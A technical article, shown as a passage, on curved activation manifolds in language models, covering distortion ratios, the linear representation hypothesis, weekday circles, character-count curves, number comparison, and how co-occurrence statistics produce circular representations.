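# Curved Activation Spaces in Neural Networks: Manifolds, Curvature and Geodesic Distortion

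## What it means for a representation to be flat or curved

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers. A language model computes one such list for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The list for one layer and one token position is called an activation. In Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

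Interpretability research tries to work out what the positions of activations mean. Researchers have usually treated concepts as directions, such as a "French" direction or a "past tense" direction, and an activation as the sum of the directions that apply. Newer work finds that some concepts, especially those with an order or a cycle, lie along curves instead. How much this matters depends on what "flat" and "curved" mean, and both words have several meanings that are easy to confuse.

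### Concepts as directions

The idea that models represent concepts as directions began with word embeddings, the vectors that older models assigned to single words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces it to a 2013 finding that the step from "queen" to "king" nearly equals the step from "woman" to "man". The pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75% of analogies on one kind of test but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark.

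In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic called a representation linear if its features correspond to directions in activation space. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and "concept" means much the same here. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became common after that, with Lee and colleagues counting five papers that contain it by the end of 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025.

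In 2024 Chris Olah went back over the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and settled on two properties. One is composition as addition: a network represents several features at once by adding their vectors. The other is intensity as scaling: the stronger a feature is, or the surer the model is that it applies, the longer its vector. If a passage is probably about Monday but leaves room for doubt, the Monday vector should still be there, only shorter. In symbols, an activation h is

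h = b + x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

where each w is a feature's direction, each x is its intensity, and b is a constant offset. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes both properties and argues, from steering experiments of his own, that neither is safe to rely on.

Neither adding nor scaling requires a feature to be one-dimensional. Olah admitted that the 2022 definition had mixed one-dimensionality with these two properties, which he thought mattered far more. Most interpretability methods can adapt if some features turn out to need two or three dimensions, but if adding and scaling fail, researchers have to start again on questions as basic as how to read a network's weights.

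### A circle of weekdays

Take all the inputs whose answer is "Wednesday", average their activations at one layer, and call the average a centroid. Do the same for the other six days. Suppose the seven centroids sit at equal spacing on a perfect circle, an idealised version of the rings that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found in real language models. One can write every point of the circle as

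h(θ) = c + r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

where c is the centre, r the radius, u and v two perpendicular directions of length 1, and θ the angle that picks out the day. Most of the vocabulary of curved spaces is already in this example.

The circle is a manifold, meaning a set that looks like ordinary flat space if one zooms in far enough on any point. The ambient space is the space that contains it, which here has 4,096 dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions one can move in without leaving the manifold. For the circle it is one, because one can only move forward or backward through the week.

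The tangent space at a point on a circle is the straight line that touches the circle there and runs in the same direction. *Foundations of Riemannian Geometry for Riemannian Optimization* (Ghojogh, 2026) describes the tangent space as a linear approximation of the manifold around that point. The approximation is good near the point but worsens quickly. At a short distance s along a circle of radius r, the gap between the circle and the line is about s²/(2r), so doubling the distance quadruples the gap. A curve can therefore look straight when only close neighbours are compared.

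A metric is a rule that gives the length of each small step, and a geodesic is the shortest path between two points under a given metric. If steps have their ordinary length, the geodesic is a straight line when the path can go anywhere in the ambient space, and the shorter arc when it has to stay on the circle. In practice, one measures distance along a curve by adding up many small straight steps. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) do this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* to compute distances on the curves they fit to weekdays, months, letters and ages.

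Real activations are messier than an ideal smooth manifold. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) use a few hundred distinct facts per task, each in about 21 paraphrases. They decline to claim that a true smooth manifold runs through the activations, and claim only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful. This narrower claim is the right one, and "the activation manifold" is best read as shorthand for such an approximation.

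### The distortion ratio

The distortion ratio of two points is the geodesic distance between them along the manifold divided by the straight-line distance. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) applies a ratio of this kind to language-model activations and averages it over random pairs of points. Since no path is shorter than the straight line, the ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the straight line between the two points stays on the manifold. This assumes that both distances are in the same units. If the path is measured in activation space and the straight line in rescaled coordinates, the ratio will reflect the rescaling as well as the bending.

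For the circle the ratio takes three lines to derive. Two points an angle θ apart (in radians, with θ no more than π) have an arc of length rθ between them. To get the straight line, draw the triangle formed by the two points and the centre and cut it in half. Each half is a right-angled triangle with long side r and angle θ/2, so half the straight line is r sin(θ/2) and the whole is 2r sin(θ/2). Dividing,

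ratio = rθ / (2r sin(θ/2)) = (θ/2) / sin(θ/2).

For small angles sin x is close to x − x³/6, which turns the formula into roughly 1 + θ²/24. Seven equally spaced weekdays are 2π/7 apart, or about 51.4 degrees. On a circle of radius 1 the numbers are these:

| Separation | Angle | Along the circle | Straight line | Ratio | 1 + θ²/24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 51.4° | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
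| Two days | 102.9° | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| Three days | 154.3° | 2.69 | 1.95 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Opposite points | 180° | 3.14 | 2.00 | 1.57 | 1.41 |

The ratio of distance along the circle to straight-line distance reaches its maximum of π/2, about 1.57, only for opposite points, and no two of the seven days are exactly opposite. The average over all 21 pairs of days is 1.19, which is surprisingly small for a circle. Neighbouring days on a perfect circle have a ratio of just 1.03, so a measured value that low does not mean the representation is nearly flat.

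The circle is the least distorted closed curve. Every closed curve, in any number of dimensions, has at least one pair of points whose ratio of distance along the curve to straight-line distance is π/2 or more, and only for a circle is the largest ratio exactly π/2. The result is due to Mikhail Gromov, and *On Distortion and Thickness of Knots* contains a proof. In *Circles Minimize most Knot Energies*, Abrams, Cantarella and colleagues prove a stronger result: at every separation along a closed curve, the average straight-line distance is at most that on a circle of the same length. The average ratio at each separation is therefore at least the circle's. For points spread densely and evenly along a closed curve, this means the average ratio over all pairs cannot be below about 1.17, so a reported mean of 1.05 must be mistaken. The mean ratio for an open curve can be as low as 1, because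 the curve can be straight.

### Why the ratio is not a curvature

The radius cancels out of the formula, so circles of weekdays with radius 1 and radius 100 have exactly the same ratios. But the standard definition of a circle's curvature is 1/r, which makes the smaller circle a hundred times more curved.

The same curve can also give different ratios. If the twelve months lie on the same circle as the seven weekdays, neighbouring months are only 30 degrees apart and have a ratio of 1.01, while neighbouring weekdays have a ratio of 1.03. The ratio measures how far apart two points are around the circle.

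Raval and colleagues tested their steering method on synthetic data, patches of spheres in 512 dimensions, and found that the ratio rose as they shrank the sphere. Shrinking an exact sphere doesn't change any ratio unless the points also come to cover a wider angle, as they do when a patch stays the same size while the sphere shrinks.

To get a curvature one needs a length as well. If s is the distance along the arc, then θ = s/r and the ratio is about 1 + s²/24r². Knowing the ratio and s, one can solve for r. For shapes other than circles there is a theorem of Boissonnat, Lieutier and Wintraecken, which *Building confidence regions for Reeb graphs using the interleaving distance* (2026) puts to use. It concerns the reach of a set, which is the largest distance τ such that every point of the ambient space closer to the set than τ has a single nearest point on it. (A circle's reach is its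 radius, because the centre is equally near to every point.) If two points are a straight-line distance d apart, with d less than 2τ, the geodesic between them is at most

2τ arcsin(d/2τ),

which is precisely the arc of a circle of radius τ. So a set with reach τ distorts distances no worse than that circle does. Run backwards, a measured ratio together with a measured straight line puts an upper limit on the reach. A ratio of 1.38 over a straight line of 1.95 means a reach of at most 1; the same ratio over a straight line of 19.5 allows a reach of up to 10. Even then the reach is not quite a radius of curvature, since a gently bending curve that doubles back and nearly touches itself has a small reach as well.

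### Bending in space and curvature within

"Curvature" has two meanings in geometry, and activation studies often don't specify which one they mean. Extrinsic curvature is bending within the surrounding space, while intrinsic curvature is the kind an inhabitant could detect without leaving the surface. Ghojogh explains the difference with an ant on a sheet of paper. Folding the sheet smoothly gives it extrinsic curvature but no intrinsic curvature, because the distances the ant can walk stay the same. A hilly landscape has intrinsic curvature, because it can't be flattened without stretching. *The geometry of nonlinear least squares with applications to sloppy models* (2010) makes the same distinction with a cylinder, and adds that a surface with intrinsic curvature always has extrinsic curvature too.

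The distortion ratio detects extrinsic curvature. Two points a quarter-turn apart around a rolled sheet have a ratio of 1.11, and so do two points a quarter-turn apart on a sphere. But the sphere is also intrinsically curved, since one can draw a triangle on it with three right angles, while the rolled sheet is not. A curve never has intrinsic curvature, because bending a line does not change distances along it. The weekday circle is therefore intrinsically flat, and all its curvature comes from how it sits in the surrounding space.

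A high ratio of shortest-path distance to straight-line distance does not guarantee that a surface bends. If a flat sheet has a hole in it, the shortest path on the sheet between two points on opposite sides of the hole has to go around it, so the ratio is above 1 even though the sheet has no curvature of any kind. In activation data, a hole may only be a region that the chosen prompts didn't cover.

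The word "curvature" also refers to two other quantities. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) uses it for the angle between successive steps as activations move from token to token through a sentence. *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?* (Byrman, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies hyperbolic embeddings, where the designers give the space a constant negative curvature.

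### Curved and still linearly readable

Linear tools mostly work on a concept that lies on a circle, so lying on a curve does not by itself make a concept inaccessible to them.

The formula for h(θ) uses two directions, u and v, so the circle lies in a flat plane inside the 4,096-dimensional space. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021), a review about brains, calls the number of flat dimensions needed to contain a manifold its embedding dimension. A flat ring has intrinsic dimension one and embedding dimension two. Warping the ring out of its plane raises the embedding dimension to three or more, while the intrinsic dimension stays at one. One of the review's examples is the activity of head-direction cells in mice, which forms a ring twisted like an elastic band.

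A linear probe is a simple model that takes weighted sums of the activation's entries. One weighted sum recovers cos θ and another recovers sin θ, and together they determine the day. Picking out a single day takes only one weighted sum. For example, if we project each centroid, measured from the centre, onto the direction of Wednesday, Wednesday's projection is r, Tuesday's and Thursday's are 0.62r, and those of the other four days are negative. Any threshold between 0.62r and r therefore linearly separates Wednesday from the other days.

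A linear probe cannot read off the position in the week as a single number. Any weighted sum of the entries rises and falls like a wave around the circle, while the day number climbs from 1 to 7 and then drops back to 1. The best linear fit to the numbers 1 to 7 explains about 66% of their variance, whichever day one counts from. A linear probe with two outputs can read the position on the circle perfectly, so whether the weekday circle is "linearly readable" depends on the probe's target.

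In a real network, the manifold may also extend beyond the plane. In the same Anthropic note, Olah warned against assuming that a manifold that looks clean in its first few principal components (the directions of greatest variation) has only noise in the others. The remaining dimensions may keep neighbouring points far enough apart for the network to distinguish them.

### Which versions of the hypothesis a curve contradicts

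Smith (2024) split the hypothesis into a strong version, on which all the features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak version, on which some are. A weekday circle, if it really is one feature, refutes the strong version. It is weaker evidence against softer wordings, such as "all or the vast majority" in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), and it is consistent with the weak version. Lee and colleagues reasonably regard this as a defect of the weak version, since its defenders can answer every counterexample by saying that the feature was not among the "some".

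Engels and colleagues divide the hypothesis differently, into two claims. The first is that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line. The second is that an activation is a sum of a few such representations out of a great many. The circular representations they found count against the first claim, so they revise it and keep the second. In their revised version, each feature may occupy a small subspace of several dimensions, and the subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular.

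A circle can be described by a cosine and a sine, but these don't count as two separate features under the criterion of Engels and colleagues. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it splits into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that never occur together, like breeds of dog. A circle does not split in either way, because the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1, and no rotation of the axes removes that kind of dependence.

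*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) raises a more serious objection. It shows that ordered circles can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs features that are each one-dimensional. If the months form a ring this way, the ring is consistent even with the one-dimensional reading, so a picture of a circle is weaker evidence against the strong version than it looks.

A circular representation can be compatible with addition and scaling, but scaling restricts where the circle can lie. Each point on the circle must define a ray from the zero point (which the offset b may shift), and every position along that ray must represent the same weekday, with intensity increasing with distance from the zero point. Meaning can therefore change only with angle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also allows meaning to vary with angle as long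 as intensity scales linearly. A circle centred on the zero point meets this condition, but a curve that crosses one ray twice does not, because the same direction would then have different meanings at different lengths.

Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that store a token's position by magnitude, in concentric layers like an onion. The points along any one ray from the center form a straight line, but the representation still violates the assumption that scaling a vector changes a feature's intensity. Curvature and failure of linearity can therefore each occur without the other.

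Park and colleagues, whose account Lee and colleagues summarise, start from pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". They ask whether all the differences share a subspace, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether steering, which adds a vector to an activation during a run to change the output, can change the concept with one fixed vector. For the concept "one day later" on the weekday circle, all the differences share a plane, and a probe with enough outputs can read the day. But steering with a fixed vector fails badly, because the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday are 154 degrees apart. The vector that moves Monday forward therefore pushes Thursday almost directly backward.

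Lee and colleagues want to replace all of these with a testable claim. For a given model, layer, feature and dataset, the test is whether a linear map plus a constant, with as many outputs as the feature needs, recovers the feature to within a stated error. Finding out whether the network also uses that representation to produce its output requires an intervention. The result of the test can depend on the choice of feature. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes told black stones from white with 62–75% accuracy, and the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99%. A representation that places the weekdays on a circle passes the test if the feature is the day's name or its angle, but fails at any strict tolerance if the feature is the day's number.

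A reliably measured ratio above 1 shows that straight-line distance misstates distance along the manifold, and that the points do not fill a single straight segment. Addition, scaling and linear readout have to be tested in other experiments, so Raval and colleagues go too far when they treat ratios away from 1 as grounds for rejecting the linearity hypothesis for activation spaces.

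## Curves found in language models: weekdays and character counts

Researchers have found two curves in language models and studied how the models use them. Weekdays lie on a circle, and the number of characters so far in the current line of text is represented along a winding curve. In both cases, changing the activations changed the model's output accordingly, so the models read information from these curves. It is harder to determine whether they also compute with the curves, for example by rotating a point three steps from Wednesday to Saturday, and the answer differs between the two cases.

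### Finding the circle

A plot reveals a circle only if one already knows which of thousands of dimensions to plot. Engels and colleagues found the right ones with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Two directions would be enough to span the circle, but nearly every point on it would then need both, and training penalises each direction used. The penalty is smaller if the dictionary instead contains many directions spread around the circle. Neighbouring directions then have small angles between them, so one can find the circle by grouping dictionary directions by angle.

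Engels and colleagues then rebuilt activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one group gave a circle of the weekdays in order, another a circle of the months, and a third a circle of the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles of weekdays and months. The first principal component usually tracked intensity, and the circle's radius grew with it. The shape is therefore closer to a cone, which fits the scaling rule well.

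Engels and colleagues also ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how badly each one splits into independent or mutually exclusive parts, and the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. They could not explain why so few of the other groups had a recognisable meaning. Circles like these may be rare, or the grouping may miss most of them.

### The circle in calendar arithmetic

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave the models calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of the 49 weekday problems and 143 of the 144 month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 has both circles but solved only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so having the circles is evidently not enough to do the arithmetic.

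Engels and colleagues intervened on the activation at the weekday's own token. They fitted a probe that maps the top five principal components there onto a circle, then moved the point on that circle from one day to another, for example from Monday to Thursday. They replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, so that nothing else in that activation could reveal the original day. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where information about the day moves to the prompt's last token.

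The plane from the autoencoder, which was trained without labels, worked nearly as well as the fitted probe's. On layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it left the original answer's score 2.01 below the new answer's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted probe. When the researchers applied both layer-8 planes to layer 6, the fitted one had no effect, but the autoencoder's still gave a gap of 2.32. They also placed the activation at a hundred angles and at radii from 0 to 2, and concluded that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

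These experiments establish where the model reads the day, but not how it adds to it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied this addition in Llama 3.1 8B. If the model adds by rotating around the week, the circle should be present where the model combines the day with the number of days. They located this step using distributed alignment search, which looks for a small subspace whose replacement changes the answer in a predicted way. The model combines the two inputs at the prompt's last token, in the layer 18 MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Replacing the input month's subspace just before this block changed the answer as predicted almost every time, but the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points just after it.

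Circular probes found a circle at the weekday's own token throughout the network, but did not reliably find one at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

The model computed an ordinary sum instead. For "six months after August" it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace from the prompt "6+8=" into a month problem, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from a month problem into an addition prompt, the model gave the month problem's sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers with a repeated digit, such as 114 for 14. Sums of 3 and 15 also stayed distinct, although both mean March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

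The circles used in the addition represent numbers and have periods such as 2, 5 and 10. For instance, a point on the circle of period 10 gives a sum's last digit. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons that the model uses for weekdays, months, hours and plain sums. Switching these neurons off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. The weekday circle therefore stores the input and later the answer, while the addition happens elsewhere. The evidence covers only one model and questions that count forward, and how the model converts 14 to February is still unexplained.

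### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues had another reason to think the circle was continuous. In Mistral 7B, the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated this in Llama 3.1 8B with 22 clock times and found the same drift, but it never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused drifts of similar size.

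The drift also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed it by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change outside the weekday plane changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does store the time of day, but not on the circle.

Ordinary text doesn't fill the gaps between weekdays on the circle either. Gupta and colleagues took web excerpts that end in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days, which let them subtract the shift caused by the preceding words. This left seven separate clusters. Prompts that were ambiguous between two days moved activations inward by 21–27% at an even split, rather than around the circle. This is close to what Olah's idea of intensity predicts, where a less certain Monday has a shorter vector.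 So when researchers measure distance along the circle, the arc between two days is mostly their own interpolation.

### From token lengths to a character count

Weekdays take only seven values, so gaps between them are perhaps unsurprising, but character counts span a much longer scale. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word and its preceding space would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct next token is a newline. The model has to infer this from tokens, whose lengths in characters are not directly visible to it.

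The researchers wrapped test prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a winding curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe nevertheless predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so the curve is easy to mistake for a straight line. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, that R² would still leave a typical error of about five characters. The curve's bends separate neighbouring counts enough that they can be distinguished more precisely.

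Gurnee and colleagues found the curve using a sparse dictionary similar to an autoencoder's. Ten of its features respond to ranges of the character count, one of them to roughly 35–55 characters and another to 45–65. About two are active at a time, and the ten together trace the curve. The team had first tried one-dimensional probes but made little progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't store cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width.

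Attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, compute the count. Each head in layer 0 attends to the last newline for a certain number of tokens, s, and then spreads its attention over up to r recent tokens. While it attends to the newline, the head writes an estimate of about 4s characters, since the average token has about four. Once the head no longer attends to the newline at all, the estimate becomes about 4(s + r). The head then adjusts the estimate up if the tokens in its range are longer than average, or down if they are shorter.

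Each layer-0 head's output lies almost on a straight ray. The curve appears only in the sum of these outputs, because the heads switch from one estimate to the other at different points in the line of text. Five heads in layer 0 predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

To check that the model relies on this curve, Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the subspace that contains it. The model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a newline. In the aluminum example, they then subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. Making this swap within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They compared six dimensions with the full activation, so the experiment doesn't show whether one dimension would also have been enough.

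### Rotating one curve against another

The model represents the line width k on a second curve, in its activations at the newline tokens. To detect the end of the line, it has to compare k with the character count i at another token. An attention head compares two tokens by multiplying each token's activation by a matrix and taking the dot product of the results. A high dot product makes the head attend from one token to the other.

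A simplified version with circles shows how this can work. Put the count at angle ai on one circle and the width at angle ak on another. If the head's matrices lay the circles on top of each other with an extra turn of φ, the score is

cos(a(k − i) − φ),

which is highest when k − i = φ/a. The score depends only on the space remaining, so the same head works for lines of different widths. Gurnee and colleagues found heads of this kind in Haiku. They "twist" the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

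Gurnee and colleagues observed that each head responds most at its own distance from the end of the line of text, a pattern that straight-line representations could not produce. If each activation is a fixed vector plus the count or width times a fixed direction, the score always has the form α + βi + γk + δik, where i is the character count and k is the line width. For a given count, the score can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant as the width changes, so it never peaks at a chosen distance. (This leaves out the normalisation that models apply before attention, which can itself bend a line.) Gurnee and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a one-dimensional code would give no usable threshold at all. That is true of a line through the origin, but a line with an offset could produce the score i − k, which rises as the line of text fills up.

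Haiku's actual curve is more complicated than a circle. Most winding curves have no linear map that slides them along themselves, but curves built from sines and cosines of several frequencies do. For the same number of dimensions, these waves capture at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's curve than principal components do.

A single attention head cannot precisely estimate the number of characters remaining. One head, for example, gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku has sets of about three such heads with different offsets, each most sensitive over a different range. Their outputs add up to a new curve that represents the number of characters remaining, with 92% of its variance in two dimensions. Swapping positions on this curve changed whether the model predicted a newline.

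### A flat boundary and some visual illusions

Near the end of the network, the model combines the space remaining on the line with the length of the word it is about to write. It represents each quantity along a curve that bends only slightly, and the two curves lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Because the activation contains the sum of the two representations, each pair of values has its own position, and a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues fitted this boundary to averaged activations in three dimensions and then tested it on real text, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. This means that a randomly chosen line break scored higher than a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time. Part of the remaining error comes from Haiku's mistakes in predicting the next word.

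Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a failure. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@" in git diffs (listings of code changes), where "@@" can mark the point from which to start counting. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew these heads away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break. They called this a visual illusion and tried 180 character pairs to see how specific it was. The newline originally had a probability of 0.79, and it remained the most likely next token with most pairs. The few pairs that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols such as ">>" and "||", and the disruption was greater when more of the heads' attention shifted away from the newline. This is good evidence about the heads but little evidence about the curve's shape, since a model that counted along a straight line from the last newline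 would make the same mistake.

### The count curve in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on it. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes a search for the curve in open models using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives the layer where a linear probe predicted the position best, the R² at that layer, the share of variance in the first three principal components, and how often the model predicted a newline where one was due.

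| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components | Newlines predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% | 12–20% across sizes |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% | 77.9% |

The stronger models also had a smooth, ordered curve, so it isn't peculiar to Haiku, but several details differed. Position was most readable in Haiku's first two layers, but always later in the other models, and in a version of Gemma 3 the best layer was the 18th. Three components were usually enough, while Haiku's curve needed six. GPT-2 had only a weak and ragged curve, and T-Tech suspects the training data is the cause. Model size doesn't explain it, because even the largest GPT-2 predicted far fewer newlines than the smaller Pythia-410m.

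The position probe works slightly better on Pythia-160m, but Pythia-410m predicts newlines nearly twice as often, so a readable position guarantees little about newline prediction. All the lines have the same width, so the characters used and the characters left always add up to about 150, and the probe cannot distinguish a count of characters from an estimate of the remaining space. T-Tech ran no interventions and did not look for rotating heads, so the reproduction confirms the curve but not the mechanism.

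*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* looks for the same mechanism in other tasks, which involve bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. In two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B, clean one-dimensional curves appeared only where the model could get the value from the current token. Tasks that require collecting information across positions gave higher-dimensional or incoherent shapes. Haiku's curve is an exception to this pattern, because a character count is a running total over many tokens. The twisting for indentation was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma models, and it kept the values in order, but the Qwen3-4B heads that twisted number representations scrambled the order.

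### A comparison that uses single directions

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied a task that seems similar to line-breaking and reached the opposite conclusion in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, for the larger of two two-digit numbers. Its activations for numbers lie on a curve, as in other models, but it relies mostly on single directions to compare them.

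The main test copies part of an activation from one prompt, such as a comparison of 99 with 61, into another, such as a comparison of 12 with 61. If the copied part makes the model treat the first number as the larger one, the model answers "12", because it selects a position and then outputs the number there. The score is the share of prompts on which the first digit of the answer changes in this way. Copying the component along one direction, u, at the first number's token in layer 13 scored 0.94.

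That result is less clear than it looks, because copying the entire activation at the same token scored only 0.07. Hindupur and colleagues found u by distributed alignment search, which selects a direction for its effect on the answer, and they acknowledge that this method can find shortcuts. The evidence from the second number's token is more convincing. The direction there is the top principal component, which is not selected for its effect on the answer, and it scored 0.79, compared with 0.98 for the whole activation.

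In layer 14, an attention head copies the first number to the second number's token, where the two directions are almost perpendicular. The activation there contains the sum

v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ the directions, and f₁ and f₂ give the position along each. Copying just the plane of v₁ and v₂ scored 0.81 when the first number differed between the prompts and 0.95 when the second did. Copying the whole activation scored 0.83 and 0.99. So two dimensions out of 3,584 do nearly as well as all of them.

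Neurons then compare the numbers in two stages. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to limited ranges of the numbers or compare them within such a range, and six in layer 15 combine the results into a comparison that holds across all ranges. Freezing these twelve neurons greatly reduced the effect of copying the plane. With three numbers, the model again added one direction per number, but copying a direction mostly shifted the candidate answers' scores without changing the answer.

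### When a computation needs the bend

Activations can lie on a curve even when a computation uses only a linear projection of it. If h(y) is the activation for the number y, projecting it onto a direction w gives a single value, f(y) = w · h(y). If f always increases with y, comparing f(a) with f(b) gives the same result as comparing a with b, however much the curve winds through other dimensions. The values don't have to be evenly spaced, and in Qwen they roughly follow the logarithm of the number. Similarly, on a spiral staircase, height is enough to tell which of two people is further up. The direction they face is separate information that another computation might need, as addition needs the last digit.

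Seen this way, the two papers largely agree. The last step in Haiku has the same form as the comparison in Qwen. In both, two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions are added, and a flat boundary divides the results. Haiku needs the curvature earlier, when an attention head has to respond to two values, stored at different tokens, that differ by a particular amount. Qwen avoids that problem because an attention head first copies one number to the other's token, where neurons can work on the sum.

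The evidence on each side is incomplete. Hindupur and colleagues show that single directions are enough to change the answer, but not that the model depends on them, and they limit their claim to ordered concepts that don't repeat in a cycle. Gurnee and colleagues show that six dimensions are enough, but leave open whether fewer would work. A fairer comparison would run both swaps in the same model on the same task, one along the single best direction and the other along the whole curve. If the single direction has the same effect, the curvature contributes nothing to that computation, however large the curve's distortion ratio is.

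## Why training produces curves, and which shapes to expect

A measured distortion ratio is easier to judge if we know what shape to expect for the concept, and partial theories now predict this. The most developed one derives circles and arches from how often words occur near each other in text. Others start from what a network has to do, such as tell apart 150 positions in a line using only a few dimensions. The theories predict broadly the same shapes for cyclic and ordered concepts, but different curve lengths, which affect the ratio.

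### Circles and arches from word counts

January appears near February in text more often than near August. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, argue that regularities like this are enough to produce the curves. Their proofs concern word embeddings, where training makes the dot product of two words' vectors roughly equal to

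log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ],

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate frequencies. This similarity is positive if the words occur together more often than chance.

The main assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that similarity depends only on how far apart two values are. January and March are then as similar as June and August. Karkada and colleagues found that months and years in English Wikipedia both follow this rule closely, and that similarity falls roughly exponentially with distance.

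For a cycle, the table of similarities is then a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sines and cosines. To see why, put weekday j at angle 2πj/7 and take a cosine wave that completes m cycles a week. Multiplying the wave by the matrix replaces each day's value with a weighted sum over all seven days, and the two days that lie d days before and after have the same weight, C_d. Because cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b, each such pair contributes a multiple of the original wave. The whole wave therefore comes back with only its size changed, by the factor

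λₘ = C₀ + 2C₁ cos(2πm/7) + 2C₂ cos(4πm/7) + 2C₃ cos(6πm/7).

The matching sine wave has the same factor, so the two together trace a circle of radius √(2λₘ/7). From one Monday to the next, the weekday vectors go around the first circle once, the second twice and the third three times. The three circles lie in perpendicular planes.

Karkada and colleagues measured months rather than weekdays, so the weekday values here assume that a day's similarity to itself is 1 and that similarity halves with each day of separation. Under that assumption, λ₁ is 1.29, λ₂ is 0.48 and λ₃ is 0.36. (λ₀ is the part that all days share, and subtracting the mean removes it.) The first circle has 61% of the variance, so a plot of the top two principal components shows a perfect ring and leaves out the other 39%.

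Leaving it out changes the distortion ratio greatly. Two vectors of length 1 with similarity C are √(2 − 2C) apart, which gives the distances below. The path between two days runs in straight steps through the days in between.

| Days apart | Similarity | Straight line | Ratio in all six dimensions | Ratio in the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
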